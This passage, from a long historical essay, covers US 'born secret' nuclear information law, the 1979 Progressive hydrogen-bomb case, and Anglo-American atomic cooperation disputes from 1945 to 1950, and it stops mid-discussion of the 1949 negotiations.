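If a researcher without a clearance makes a discovery covered by the McMahon Act, the Commission considers her notes Restricted Data as soon as she writes them. She has committed no crime, but she may have to report the discovery. If she publishes it with reason to believe that a foreign government will benefit, she could go to prison for ten years. Quist points out that she might not be allowed to keep her notes, because she has no clearance.

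**Classification by executive order.** In March 1940, Roosevelt used an executive order, a directive from the president to the executive branch, to set up a general classification system, which also covered the Manhattan Project. According to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, the American system split in two in 1946, when atomic information came under its own statute and everything else stayed under executive orders. Under those orders, information is classified only if an official decides that it needs protection. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order also barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it. The physicist's notes would not be classified under this system, although the government could still impose secrecy if she applied for a patent.

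**The Espionage Act of 1917.** This law protects information relating to national defence, whether or not anybody has classified it. Whether its relevant provisions apply depends on what the person intended or had reason to believe. Secretary Patterson had told McMahon's committee that the Act did not cover discoveries by private people. If he was right, the physicist could publish. But his statement may have been too broad. Mary Cheh, a law professor, thought the Act might sometimes apply to private atomic work, and the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted her article.

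If the physicist lived in Britain, Section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911 would not cover her discovery, which was never official information. That section dealt with leaks of such information, mainly by public servants and contractors. Section 1, on spying, applied to anybody who, for a purpose harmful to the state, obtained or passed on information that might be useful to an enemy. British courts convicted Nunn May and Fuchs under Section 1, which carried a maximum sentence of fourteen years. The physicist would be guilty under it if she gave her work to a hostile government for such a purpose, but the work would not be secret from its creation.

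The McMahon Act is the only one of the four laws that determines the status of her notes by their subject. The other three depend on an official's decision, on where the information came from, or on what she intends to do with it.

### *Scientific American*, 1950

In March 1950, the Commission tried for the first time to stop a magazine from publishing material. It asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for the deleted material, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

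The episode shows how much the Commission could achieve just by asking. It is weaker evidence about privately developed ideas, because Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war and had known the government's secrets for years. Since the magazine complied, no judge had to decide whether the Commission could have compelled it.

### What Congress changed in 1954

By 1953 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and they could not do so without information that was almost all secret. Congress replaced the McMahon Act with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It left the definition of Restricted Data nearly intact but made the data easier to release and to share. (The new rules on sharing with other countries belong to the history of the British alliance.)

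The 1954 Act's main change was to the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release only what would not "adversely affect" defence and security. Read strictly, this ruled out anything that might do the slightest harm. The 1954 Act allowed the Commission to release data whose publication involved no "undue risk", so officials could accept a small risk in exchange for some benefit, such as a working power industry. Congress also told the Commission to review its secrets continuously.

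The 1954 Act also created a second category, which officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret. It concerns the military use of atomic weapons rather than their design. The Commission and the Defense Department could move such information out of Restricted Data when they agreed that ordinary military security would protect it. Officers who had to handle the weapons could then read it with their normal military clearances. Publishing it required a further joint decision, and the president would settle any disagreement.

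Two other provisions affected how far secrecy from birth extended. The first allowed the Commission and the CIA to remove information about foreign atomic programmes from Restricted Data. Quist infers that such information must start as Restricted Data, wherever it originates. The second denied the Commission any power to restrict information beyond what the law had granted it. The Commission opposed this clause because it seemed designed to take away "implied or inherent authority", but Congress passed it anyway. Cheh considers the clause the most important evidence that Congress had not given the Commission power over private research.

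### The centrifuge companies and the rule that never took effect

Companies that wanted the Commission's data had to accept its security rules, either by signing a contract or, from 1955, by holding an access permit. This gave the Commission control without having to claim that private ideas were Restricted Data.

The arrangement came under strain in 1960, when several American companies considered developing the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so keeping American companies out of the field would put them at a disadvantage. But the Commission worried that centrifuges might let other countries make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants.

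In June 1960 the Commission's staff noticed that a company that built a centrifuge without asking for government data would not need a permit and would have no obligations to the Commission. In April 1961 the Commission extended its permit rules to centrifuge work whether or not a company wanted its data. According to Hewlett, this implied that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data, though the Commission avoided saying so plainly.

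In July 1964 the staff drafted a more direct regulation, Part 26, that would have required private people to get permission before sharing Restricted Data they had produced themselves. It covered a person "even though he may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". The staff had considered banning private exchanges of centrifuge data altogether, but rejected the idea because a ban would raise too sharply the question of whether the government was taking people's property without compensation.

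The Justice Department was not persuaded. One of its lawyers, Wayne Barrett, argued in 1965 that Congress would have explicitly mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private ideas. He went through the Act section by section and concluded that each one concerned the Commission's own policy, its contractors and licensees, or espionage. Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the Commission, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett should read the sections together, in light of the public's fear in 1945 of losing the secret of the bomb. Hewlett judges that Parks put the regulation "in an historical context" that made its legal basis look better, but did not really refute Barrett.

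The Commission published the proposal in May 1967. The New York City Bar Association replied that Congress had never considered privately produced data, because there was hardly any until after 1954. It also argued that the rule would violate the First Amendment's protections of speech and the press. The American Civil Liberties Union agreed. The Commission's lawyers tried to meet the objections with narrower definitions, but their colleagues complained that these left loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for further study, and the effort ended there.

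In the meantime, the Commission got much of what it wanted by other means. Quist says that in the mid to late 1960s it asked four companies with access permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did. When a Michigan company, KMS Industries, reported in 1969 that it was studying how to set off fusion in small fuel pellets with lasers, the Commission returned to its old practice of negotiating unpaid contracts that gave it control over the data. These companies had good reasons to cooperate with the agency that dominated their industry, so their compliance is weak evidence that the law required it.

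Patents gave the government another way to control private inventors. Keith Brueckner of KMS applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets for fusion. The government put the application under a secrecy order that October and lifted the order four years later. The Patent Office then refused him a patent because it considered the pellets useful only in a weapon, but an appeals court overruled it in 1980. By then the Energy Department, which had taken over the Commission's secrecy work, was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned applications. An inventor who avoided the Patent Office still had to report the invention to the department, which could decide that it was Restricted Data.

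### *The Progressive*, 1979

The doctrine finally reached a court in March 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. In late February the magazine's managing editor sent the manuscript to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

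The government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts start from a strong presumption that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had allowed narrow exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War.

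The government's lawyers argued that Morland's article was Restricted Data even if it was his own original work, because such information was "classified at birth". They therefore did not need to show that he had received stolen secrets. Goodale (1979) quoted their briefs in *'Born Classified'* a few days before the ruling. He was an executive of the *New York Times*, which had won the Pentagon Papers case, so he was hardly neutral, but he identified a real problem with the government's argument. The lawyers accepted that some of Morland's facts were public but objected that nobody had put them together before. Goodale answered that every invention combines known facts.

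On 26 March Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would last until a full trial. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* gave the length of the banned article as 3,350 words. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources.
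2. Nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid blind alleys and get its bomb sooner.
3. The Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical and the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment. No statute had specifically covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered the article.
4. The public could debate nuclear policy without these technical details.
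5. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would damage a precious freedom, but someone could later correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed publication, he might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct.

Warren called the last point the "disparity of risk" and relied on it most. It is a serious consideration, but a judge who weighs possible nuclear annihilation against any other loss will almost always rule for the government, however unlikely the annihilation is. He did not estimate how much Morland's article would increase the chance of war.

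The first step also proved weak. Bethe, whose article the Commission had cut in 1950, swore for the government that published sources did not reveal the main ideas in Morland's manuscript. Several experts for the defence disagreed. One of them, Theodore Postol, who later co-wrote *Born Secret*, used one of Bethe's own articles as a source.

Warren regretted having to decide. He had offered both sides a panel of five mediators and issued the injunction when they did not agree to it. He predicted that the case would go to the Supreme Court.

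MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes how the secrecy collapsed. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, pointing out published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Judge Warren refused to lift the injunction, in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published it and others threatened to follow.

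With nothing left to protect, the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on whether Warren had been right (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so his opinion remains the decision of a single trial judge at a preliminary stage. The magazine published the article in November. More than twenty years later, Quist knew of no other case in which the government had taken a private party to court over Restricted Data after it refused to comply.

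Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman, complained in 1980 that the government was still threatening scientists with prosecution to keep them quiet while conceding that a prosecution would probably fail. He urged Congress to clarify the law. The Attorney General had given Congress much the same advice in 1947.

### The 1998 rule and the laser process

In 1998 the Energy Department published its first formal regulations on classifying and declassifying Restricted Data. To protect private people, the regulations let only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary decide that privately generated information was Restricted Data, and only personally and in writing.

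The Secretary first used this power on 26 June 2001, for information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). Laser enrichment raises the same worry that centrifuges did in 1960, because a compact and efficient method could help a country make bomb material in secret.

The 1998 rule fits awkwardly with the idea that the data is secret from birth. If private information is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, the Secretary's signature only confirms that status, but someone working alone can hardly be sure of it before the Secretary signs. Quist noticed a similar tension in another part of the regulations, which told officials not to classify information if there was "significant doubt" about the need to. He doubted that the Act gave them this choice. In practice, the department had moved private information closer to the ordinary system, in which a named official has to decide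 whether information is classified.

### The arguments for and against the doctrine

Supporters of making nuclear weapons information secret from its creation argue that a single publication could do grave harm and could not be withdrawn afterwards. Critics mostly accept that this could happen but dispute how often it does.

The next premise is that officials cannot classify a discovery they have not heard of, so without automatic secrecy a scientist could publish something disastrous before anyone in government had read it. The government made this argument in 1979, and it is the best reason for the doctrine. But it justifies only a delay long enough for officials to examine the work, whereas Restricted Data stays secret until they choose to release it.

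A third premise is that information is equally dangerous whatever its source. A bomb built from a private citizen's calculations would be just as destructive as one built from stolen plans. This is true, but the source can still matter to the law, because an employee who accepted a clearance has promised to keep the government's secrets and someone working at home has not.

The government's lawyers argued that it was unsurprising for Restricted Data to be secret from its creation, because Congress had made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. In 1946 almost nobody outside the government could have produced much Restricted Data, so the rule placed little burden on private people. That burden grew after 1954, when Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies.

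The First Amendment case against the doctrine can be set out in four premises:

1. The government may stop a publication in advance only if it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.
2. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, so the category includes a great deal that would cause no such damage.
3. A law that restricts so much harmless speech along with the dangerous kind is too broad to be constitutional.
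4. Even if a narrower law would be valid, Congress never clearly stated that it meant to control private ideas, and courts should not assume that it did.

The first premise is open to question. The test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. Goodale presented it as the view of the court's majority, while Warren attributed it to only two justices. Warren believed the government had met the test anyway. Yet he wrote only that the article "could" help a country move faster, which falls well short of Stewart's requirement that disclosure would "surely" cause damage.

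The second premise is hard to deny, given that the definition covers power stations. The criminal penalties apply only to people who intend harm or have reason to expect it, so a defender can reply that harmless speech is safe. Cheh thought this protection too weak, because the government can easily show that a writer had reason to believe some foreign nation would benefit. Almost any useful fact about reactors would help somebody abroad. The third premise is therefore also persuasive against the category as a whole, but less so against an order that bans a few specific paragraphs about a hydrogen bomb.

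The critics have the stronger argument on the fourth premise. "All data" can certainly include private data, and Harold Green, a former Commission lawyer who doubted that the rule was constitutional, conceded that the statute allowed it. But Clark in 1947, Barrett in 1965 and the New York lawyers in 1967 all noticed that Congress had not addressed the question directly. Cheh cited *Greene v. McElroy*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision, for the principle that the government needs explicit authority from Congress before it takes constitutionally doubtful action.

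Goodale made a narrower argument about wording. The Act punishes anyone who "communicates" Restricted Data and does not mention publishing it. In the Pentagon Papers case, judges had found that a similar clause of the Espionage Act did not apply to newspapers, partly because other clauses of that law used the word "publish". Cheh disagreed with him on this, although she opposed the doctrine. The Atomic Energy Act never contrasts the two words, and when Congress was revising it in 1954, newspaper and magazine representatives themselves assumed that "communicate" included publication.

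Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute, because of the harm he expected. If he was right, the government can stop a dangerous article by proving the danger to a judge, and it needs information to be secret from its creation only when it cannot prove the danger.

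## The ban on sharing with allies and what it cut off

In the section of the McMahon Act that created Restricted Data, Congress also banned the "exchange of information with other nations" on using atomic energy "for industrial purposes." The ban would last until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed against the destructive use of atomic energy. A joint resolution has to pass both houses, so neither the Atomic Energy Commission nor the president could lift the ban alone. Congress made no exception for Britain or Canada.

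### How far the ban reached

The clause mentions industry but not weapons, which Congress had dealt with elsewhere in the Act. The penalties for passing on Restricted Data already covered an American who gave a British colleague the design of a bomb. The Act also barred the Commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government, and barred Americans from engaging "directly or indirectly" in producing it abroad. An engineer from Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State, would have broken the law by helping the British build a similar plant, even if he took no papers with him.

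The Act left two openings. Congress told the Commission to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas, which left some room for basic physics. It also provided that any later treaty, or later agreement approved by Congress, would override the Act where they conflicted. This provision did not cover the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements, which Roosevelt had made before 1946 and without Congress's approval.

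The condition for lifting the ban closely follows the three leaders' public declaration of November 1945. Attlee had meant the declaration as the partners' policy towards other countries, but Congress applied it to the partners too. Attlee did not expect the safeguards soon. In May 1946 he told other Commonwealth leaders that he was "inclined to be sceptical" about international inspection and that control would probably have to come in stages, according to the *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers* published by DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry.

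### The refusal that came before the law

In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complained to the American ambassador that people in London felt the United States had not kept its agreements at Quebec and Hyde Park. Douglas (1947), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, wrote that he had replied by citing the express terms of the American legislation. This was a fair answer in 1947, but it could not explain why the Americans had stopped sharing almost two years earlier, before that legislation existed.

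Attlee said he went to Washington in November 1945 because American officials had told the British at the end of the war that the supply of information had to stop until the governments made new arrangements. Vannevar Bush, who sat on the Combined Policy Committee, remembered it similarly. In *British Plutonium Production*, a 1948 memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, he wrote that from the winter of 1945–46 the Americans had let the close wartime relationship "fall into disuse".

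A subcommittee drafted an agreement that would have given each country the information it needed for its own atomic programme. The full committee met on 15 February 1946, according to the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. By coincidence, King announced the Canadian spy inquiry that day. The American members raised the problem of registering the agreement with the United Nations.

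To get round this, the British suggested in April that the governments sign nothing new and that the committee record its conclusions in its minutes. The Americans replied that this would still change the terms agreed at Quebec, so they would have to report it. Arneson recorded that the Canadian member supported the Americans. The talks reached a deadlock on 15 April.

Attlee urged King to take a strong position on what "full and effective cooperation" meant, but King declined. On 29 April the Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had given the Americans full information about its own work, and that an American official was stationed permanently at the Chalk River reactor site. Acheson told Truman that he saw the letter as "a method of escaping from the predicament" of interpreting the phrase. The letter shows that Canada was still giving the United States information while Britain was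 getting very little back.

### The argument between Truman and Attlee

Truman and Attlee then took up the dispute directly. *Control of Atomic Weapons* (1956), a newspaper instalment of Truman's memoirs, contains long extracts from their messages. On 16 April Attlee wrote that full cooperation could hardly mean less than a full interchange of information and a fair division of materials. He argued that engineering knowledge had accumulated in America only because the partners had agreed to build the large plants there.

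Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain build a plant after the war, and that the November memorandum was too general to create such a duty. He wrote that he "would not have signed the memorandum" if he had known of any such intention. He also did not want people to say that the three governments had called for international control and then secretly agreed the next morning to build another atomic plant.

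Attlee took until 7 June to answer, partly because he wanted to consult King. He recalled that in 1941 British scientists had been among the first to explore the bomb. Britain had then helped the American project in the "confident belief" that it would share in the results, and had concentrated at home on radar and jet engines. British negotiators had also made clear that their programme would include large plants. He argued that since the three countries were still pooling their uranium, they should keep pooling information too.

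Truman had the stronger argument about the Quebec Agreement, which allowed exchanges about large plants only where they would speed up the wartime bomb. Attlee had a better case on the November memorandum, because "the field of atomic energy" is a strange way to describe basic science alone. His best evidence was Roosevelt's promise at Hyde Park, which Truman's published account does not mention. But *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), an archive's description of what appears to be the same message, indicates that Attlee brought up an understanding about peacetime.

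Truman did not reply immediately. He explained in his memoirs that he could not make a statement of policy to Britain until Congress had acted, and that any bill was already clearly going to restrict cooperation seriously. The Combined Policy Committee met on 31 July 1946, the day before he signed the Act. It probably did not meet formally again until 3 February 1947, because the minutes it had to approve then were those of the July meeting.

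The refusal therefore predated the Act. Until August 1946, though, Truman could have changed his mind and sent the British what they wanted, whereas after that he needed Congress's approval.

### Why Congress wrote the ban

The officials who had been refusing information since 1945 argued about treaties, plants and promises rather than spies, though the Nunn May case gave any senator a reason to distrust both partners. Truman did not mention British security in the passages he printed from his April message, although the case had been public for weeks. He may have left it out to be polite, since a president would hardly tell a prime minister that his scientists could not be trusted. But when Attlee offered "all proper precautions" on security in June, he was not answering any complaint that Truman is known to have made. The clause was also a poor remedy for espionage, because it stopped authorised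 exchanges between governments, and Nunn May had passed secrets without authorisation.

The wish to keep a monopoly fits more of the evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* attributes the 1946 Act to this wish, and TIME had found that the senators agreed on keeping the secret whatever else divided them. The wish for a monopoly also explains why Congress forbade Americans to produce fissionable material abroad, a rule that has little to do with secrecy.

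Congress itself gave a third reason, the hope of international control. Its statement of purpose anticipated sharing industrial information "on a reciprocal basis" once safeguards were in place, and American officials had refused the British partly to avoid spoiling the talks at the United Nations. Many of those officials were probably sincere. But if this had been the main reason, the ban should have lost its purpose when the talks failed. The talks had stalled by 1948 and Congress kept the ban, so the hope of international control explains the clause's wording much better than why it lasted so long.

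### McMahon's remark to Churchill

A fourth explanation is that Congress did not know about the agreement it was breaking. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act."

The agreement was the one made at Quebec, and the quotation most probably comes from Churchill. He published the Quebec text in April 1954 and used it in a bitter Commons debate to accuse Attlee's government of throwing away Britain's rights. He was a witness to the private conversation but had a stake in the dispute, and McMahon, who had died in July 1952, could not correct him.

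McMahon may well have said it, since most legislators probably did not know about the wartime promises in 1946, and a senator meeting Churchill had good reason to be gracious. But the claim is hard to believe, because Truman had asked for a law on atomic energy in October 1945, and Congress would have passed one whatever Roosevelt had signed. At most, McMahon could have meant that the exchange clause would have been different.

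Even that is doubtful, because a senator who read the Quebec Agreement would have found that it included Churchill's disclaimer of commercial interests, and the clause withheld industrial information. The Hyde Park paper would have embarrassed the committee more. When Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned in 1947 that the United States had promised not to use the bomb without British consent, they were appalled and wanted to end the commitment.

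McMahon's own record also counts against the remark. He sat on the Joint Committee, whose members had been told about the wartime dealings by January 1948. He became its chairman a year later but did not get the ban repealed. In October 1951, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to communicate certain Restricted Data to other nations, but it attached restrictions and required a decision by the president and notice to the Joint Committee.

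Ignorance also cannot excuse Truman, who had spent the spring arguing over the promises and signed the Act anyway. His officials did not show the documents to the Senate committee, perhaps because they were disputing the British interpretation of them. Ignorance helps explain why so few people in Congress objected to the ban, but not why anyone wanted it.

### Building without American help

British scientists kept the knowledge they had gained before the Act. Several had helped design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who later led the British weapon project. Others had learned in Canada how to run a reactor and how to extract plutonium on a small scale.

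British scientists lacked experience of doing any of this on an industrial scale. They had not worked at Hanford, so they had to design their own large reactors and the chemical plant to separate the plutonium. They were also cut off from whatever the Americans learned after the war about making and improving weapons. Roger Makins, the British diplomat who handled these matters in Washington, tried to find out what the new law still allowed. A State Department memorandum records that when an American official asked him what cooperation "subject to existing legislation" meant, he began with an exchange of personnel. This was sensible, because visiting engineers could ask about the specific problems they faced.

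By then the British were moving towards their own bomb. Holmes (2016) used the records of Attlee's atomic energy committee to explain why in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*. In December 1946 ministers worried that supporting international control might spoil their chances of "special privileges from the Americans". Attlee still put international control first, but if it failed he would not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

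On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers decided that Britain would develop an atomic bomb. Bevin argued at the meeting that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and that other countries might also build bombs. The ministers did not consult the full Cabinet, and the government told Parliament only in May 1948, in a brief answer to a question.

Holmes writes that the McMahon Act both crippled and encouraged British policy. The crippling is easier to show than the encouragement, because Britain had announced that it would build large plutonium reactors, for possible military use, months before the Act passed, while the committee in Washington was still arguing. Truman recalled that the British demanded either finished weapons or the data to begin making them that spring. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought the decision came more from a general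 belief that a great power had to have such a weapon than from any particular event. The Act probably did not make the British want a bomb, but it removed the cheaper ways of getting one.

### Uranium and the modus vivendi

A shortage of uranium ore brought the Americans back to negotiations. The partners bought uranium jointly, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and since July 1946 they had divided new supplies equally between the United States and Britain. The British had no large reactors yet, so their half piled up unused while the American programme ran short. Bush said, "When our raw material situation became acute, we reopened negotiations with them."

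The American members of the committee met in November 1947 to plan those negotiations. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) give the subject as a programme to remove "present misunderstandings" and increase the supply of ore. Arneson lists five American aims. Four concerned uranium: the stockpile in Britain, the output of the Congo, a limit on what Britain could store, and British help in dealing with South Africa. The other was to tidy up the wartime agreements. The British wanted to exchange information, which was not among these aims. Robert Lovett did put information first when he opened the formal talks, but the minutes show that he went straight on to the difficulties the Act had caused.

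The three governments settled the terms on 7 January 1948.

| Subject | Before | Under the modus vivendi |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | The United States needed British consent | The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and the consent clause with it |
| Commercial atomic energy | Britain accepted whatever the president thought fair | The British disclaimer lapsed too |
| Uranium ore | New ore split equally | Most of it to the United States; British stocks cut to current needs |
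| Information | Almost nothing on plants or weapons | Nine areas, as far as each country's law allowed |

The British gave up a veto over the American use of atomic weapons, an extraordinary power for a weaker ally to hold. The veto was worth less in practice than on paper, because Congress was unlikely ever to respect it once its members had heard of it, and Britain needed their votes for Marshall aid, the American programme to rebuild Europe. The uranium ore was a more solid concession, because it was the one thing the Americans urgently needed. In return, the British got a list of topics on which information could be shared.

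The nine areas included health and safety, isotopes for research, the detection of distant explosions and the basic properties of reactor materials. According to the minutes of a later committee meeting, the eighth area was the design of natural-uranium reactors that would produce usable power. This was very close to the industrial information Congress had forbidden officials to share, so a cautious official always had a reason to withhold it. The list did not include weapons or the large plants for making plutonium.

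The governments recorded the arrangement as an agreed minute of the Combined Policy Committee. The British had proposed this device in April 1946, but the Americans said then that it would not get round the duty to register treaties. By 1948 there was less hope left to protect at the United Nations, which may have made registration seem less pressing. The Americans also needed the uranium by then, which probably influenced their decision to accept the device.

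### Cyril Smith's visit to England

The arrangement ran into trouble within six months. On 2 July 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to the American members of the committee that some of its technical staff had found a plutonium programme during an official visit to England and thought it was meant for weapons. The commissioners were then considering a paper on cooperation over the properties of reactor materials, and the commission's minutes show that its chairman, David Lilienthal, asked for a meeting to discuss whether the news affected it.

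Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, treated the programme as a discovery, but Bush told Forrestal that nobody at the planning meetings in November 1947 had imagined that the British would refrain from making plutonium or weapons. The report used to divide up the ore had stated that Britain wanted its share for two air-cooled reactors to produce plutonium. According to the American members' minutes for July, their chairman said that the question had not come up in the winter talks, but that he did not think the American side had assumed the British would make no weapons.

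Cyril Smith, a British-born metallurgist who had led the work on plutonium metal at Los Alamos, was due to visit Harwell that summer. The Commission's staff had cleared him to discuss the basic metallurgy of plutonium, which they classed under the properties of reactor materials. But plutonium is used in bombs as well as reactors. The metal changes its crystal structure several times as it warms, shrinking or swelling each time. Anyone casting a bomb core has to know how to control these changes, and a reactor designer might want the same facts for making fuel. McMahon's committee had faced the same difficulty in 1946, when it gave up trying to separate basic science from technique.

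Strauss and Senator Hickenlooper objected strongly when they learned what Smith had permission to discuss. The Commission sent Smith a message telling him to leave plutonium out, which seems to have reached him before the subject came up. Hewlett and Duncan link the affair with "the breakdown of cooperation" in *Atomic Shield* (1969), the next volume of the Commission's official history.

Klaus Fuchs was working at Harwell in the summer of 1948 and was still passing secrets to the Soviet Union. If Smith had talked freely there, Fuchs might have reported what he said to Moscow. But neither the British nor Strauss and Hickenlooper knew about Fuchs. Strauss and Hickenlooper objected because they did not want to help Britain make a bomb, and they would have objected even if every scientist at Harwell had been loyal.

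The exchanges in the agreed areas continued after this, though Arneson admitted that the Americans were more restrictive than the British would have liked, and he blamed the Act. The Combined Policy Committee did not approve the minutes of one of its 1948 meetings until 20 September 1949, when the three governments were starting to negotiate again.

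## How the Fuchs case ended the talks of 1949 and 1950

The modus vivendi of January 1948 was a stopgap, and by the spring of 1949 its terms for dividing uranium were about to expire. American officials also knew by then that Britain meant to make its own bombs. They decided to explore a much fuller partnership and to ask for a large concession in return. The three governments negotiated on and off from September 1949 until British police arrested Klaus Fuchs on 2 February 1950.

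Whether Fuchs prevented an agreement depends on how close the governments were to reaching one and on who else opposed it.

### The plan and the Joint Committee

In February 1949, before the talks began, General Sir William Morgan, commander of the British Army Staff in Washington, told a meeting of the Chiefs of Staff about a conversation with General Dwight Eisenhower, then presiding over the American Joint Chiefs. According to The Independent, Eisenhower had suggested that Britain might drop its atomic programme in exchange for a number of finished bombs. The British refused, and it is unclear whether the Cabinet ever considered the idea.

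The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (17 May 1949) advised the Secretary of State to consult congressional leaders first. He would then work out whether Congress had to act formally and how much to tell the public, hold preliminary talks with Britain and Canada, and negotiate terms. The Joint Committee would have to approve any agreement before it became final. This was a sensible precaution after the trouble over the wartime agreements, but it gave the committee close to a veto.

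The consultation went badly. On the evening of Thursday 14 July, Truman and his advisers put their ideas to leading members of Congress at Blair House. On Monday McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, telephoned Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. The Truman Library's *Memo of Telephone Conversation* (1949) records McMahon saying that Senator Vandenberg was angry and felt he had done a great deal for the English, and it was their turn to do something for the United States. Senators William Knowland and Eugene Millikin had offered to resign from the committee. McMahon suspected that their letters were "a stage show" and thought it juvenile to resign over a policy one disliked.

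The Senate was about to vote on the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO. Acheson worried that the quarrel might affect the vote, so he and McMahon agreed to hold a committee meeting that Wednesday. On the day of the meeting, the Northern Advocate's *U.K Canada And A-Bomb* (1949) reported that most of the committee was understood to oppose giving atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain.

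Acheson returned a week later with a statement of procedure that Truman had authorised. According to the State Department's record, this calmed most of the members, including Edwin Johnson, the sponsor of the strict secrecy bill of 1945, who said he was "greatly relieved". Hickenlooper still opposed the plan. He called the proposals basically wrong, unlawful and unjustified by any need for uranium, and he found the idea of giving away American secrets "offensive". Millikin thought the Americans "held all the aces" and could get whatever they wanted from the British by taking a firm line. Knowland feared that other members of Congress would use a pending military aid bill to forbid atomic exchanges altogether. He wanted to be able to tell them that the president could do nothing without a vote of Congress, but the Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, asked the committee not to press for a firmer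 promise than Acheson's.

Truman's public statement of 28 July was therefore modest. He said that the three governments would explore "some of the basic questions" behind a long-term policy and keep to the existing arrangements in the meantime (Truman Library, 1949).

MI5 began intercepting Fuchs's letters and calls that month, but the senators did not know. They objected to sharing with Britain for reasons of law, bargaining and national advantage, and nobody in the recorded discussion complained about British security.

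### The Soviet test and the first round

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced it on 23 September, three days after American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington.

After the Soviet test, the Americans no longer had a monopoly to protect, and the British pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons, as Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. But the test also made the Americans want more and better bombs quickly, so a small British programme that diverted uranium and physicists looked more wasteful to them than before.

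The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949), from the last day of the first round, record careful accounting of uranium supplies but do not mention the Soviet bomb. George Kennan, who led the working groups, reported that the three sides fully agreed on how much uranium they could expect each year until 1955. There would be enough for an expanded American programme, for the Canadian one, and for a British programme of two plutonium-producing reactors and a plant to enrich uranium slightly.

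The Americans had negotiated in 1947 because they were short of uranium. If there was now enough for everybody, the British had less to bargain with, but the Americans could no longer say that a British bomb would leave their own factories short.

The British also said in the report that they believed they had the resources and information to build and test atomic weapons by themselves. They were asking for help to save time and money, and wanted the Americans to know they could manage without it.

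Everyone at the meeting was optimistic. Hume Wrong, the Canadian ambassador, thought the governments could agree on a course of action within a few weeks. He was already worrying about how to present an agreement to the nine other members of NATO, who might resent being left out. The committee did not approve the minutes until 27 August 1951.

Some American defence officials favoured going further. In October Karl Compton, who ran the Defense Department's research board, told Kennan and his colleagues that he firmly supported closer cooperation because several British scientists were outstanding and could be especially useful in detecting what the Soviet Union was doing (State Department, *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949)). On 23 November Attlee told the House of Commons that the talks had made "good progress" and would resume on the 28th (Hansard (1949)).

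### The price the Americans asked

Carroll Wilson, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, set out the American position on 2 December. Arneson (1949), in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to the British Secretary*, enclosed a copy of Wilson's remarks and warned that they were not formal proposals.

Wilson began by saying that the three countries needed full cooperation, including full exchange of information on every aspect of atomic weapons, to get the most from their joint efforts. American officials had resisted this principle since 1945. Wilson then explained why it counted against what Britain wanted.

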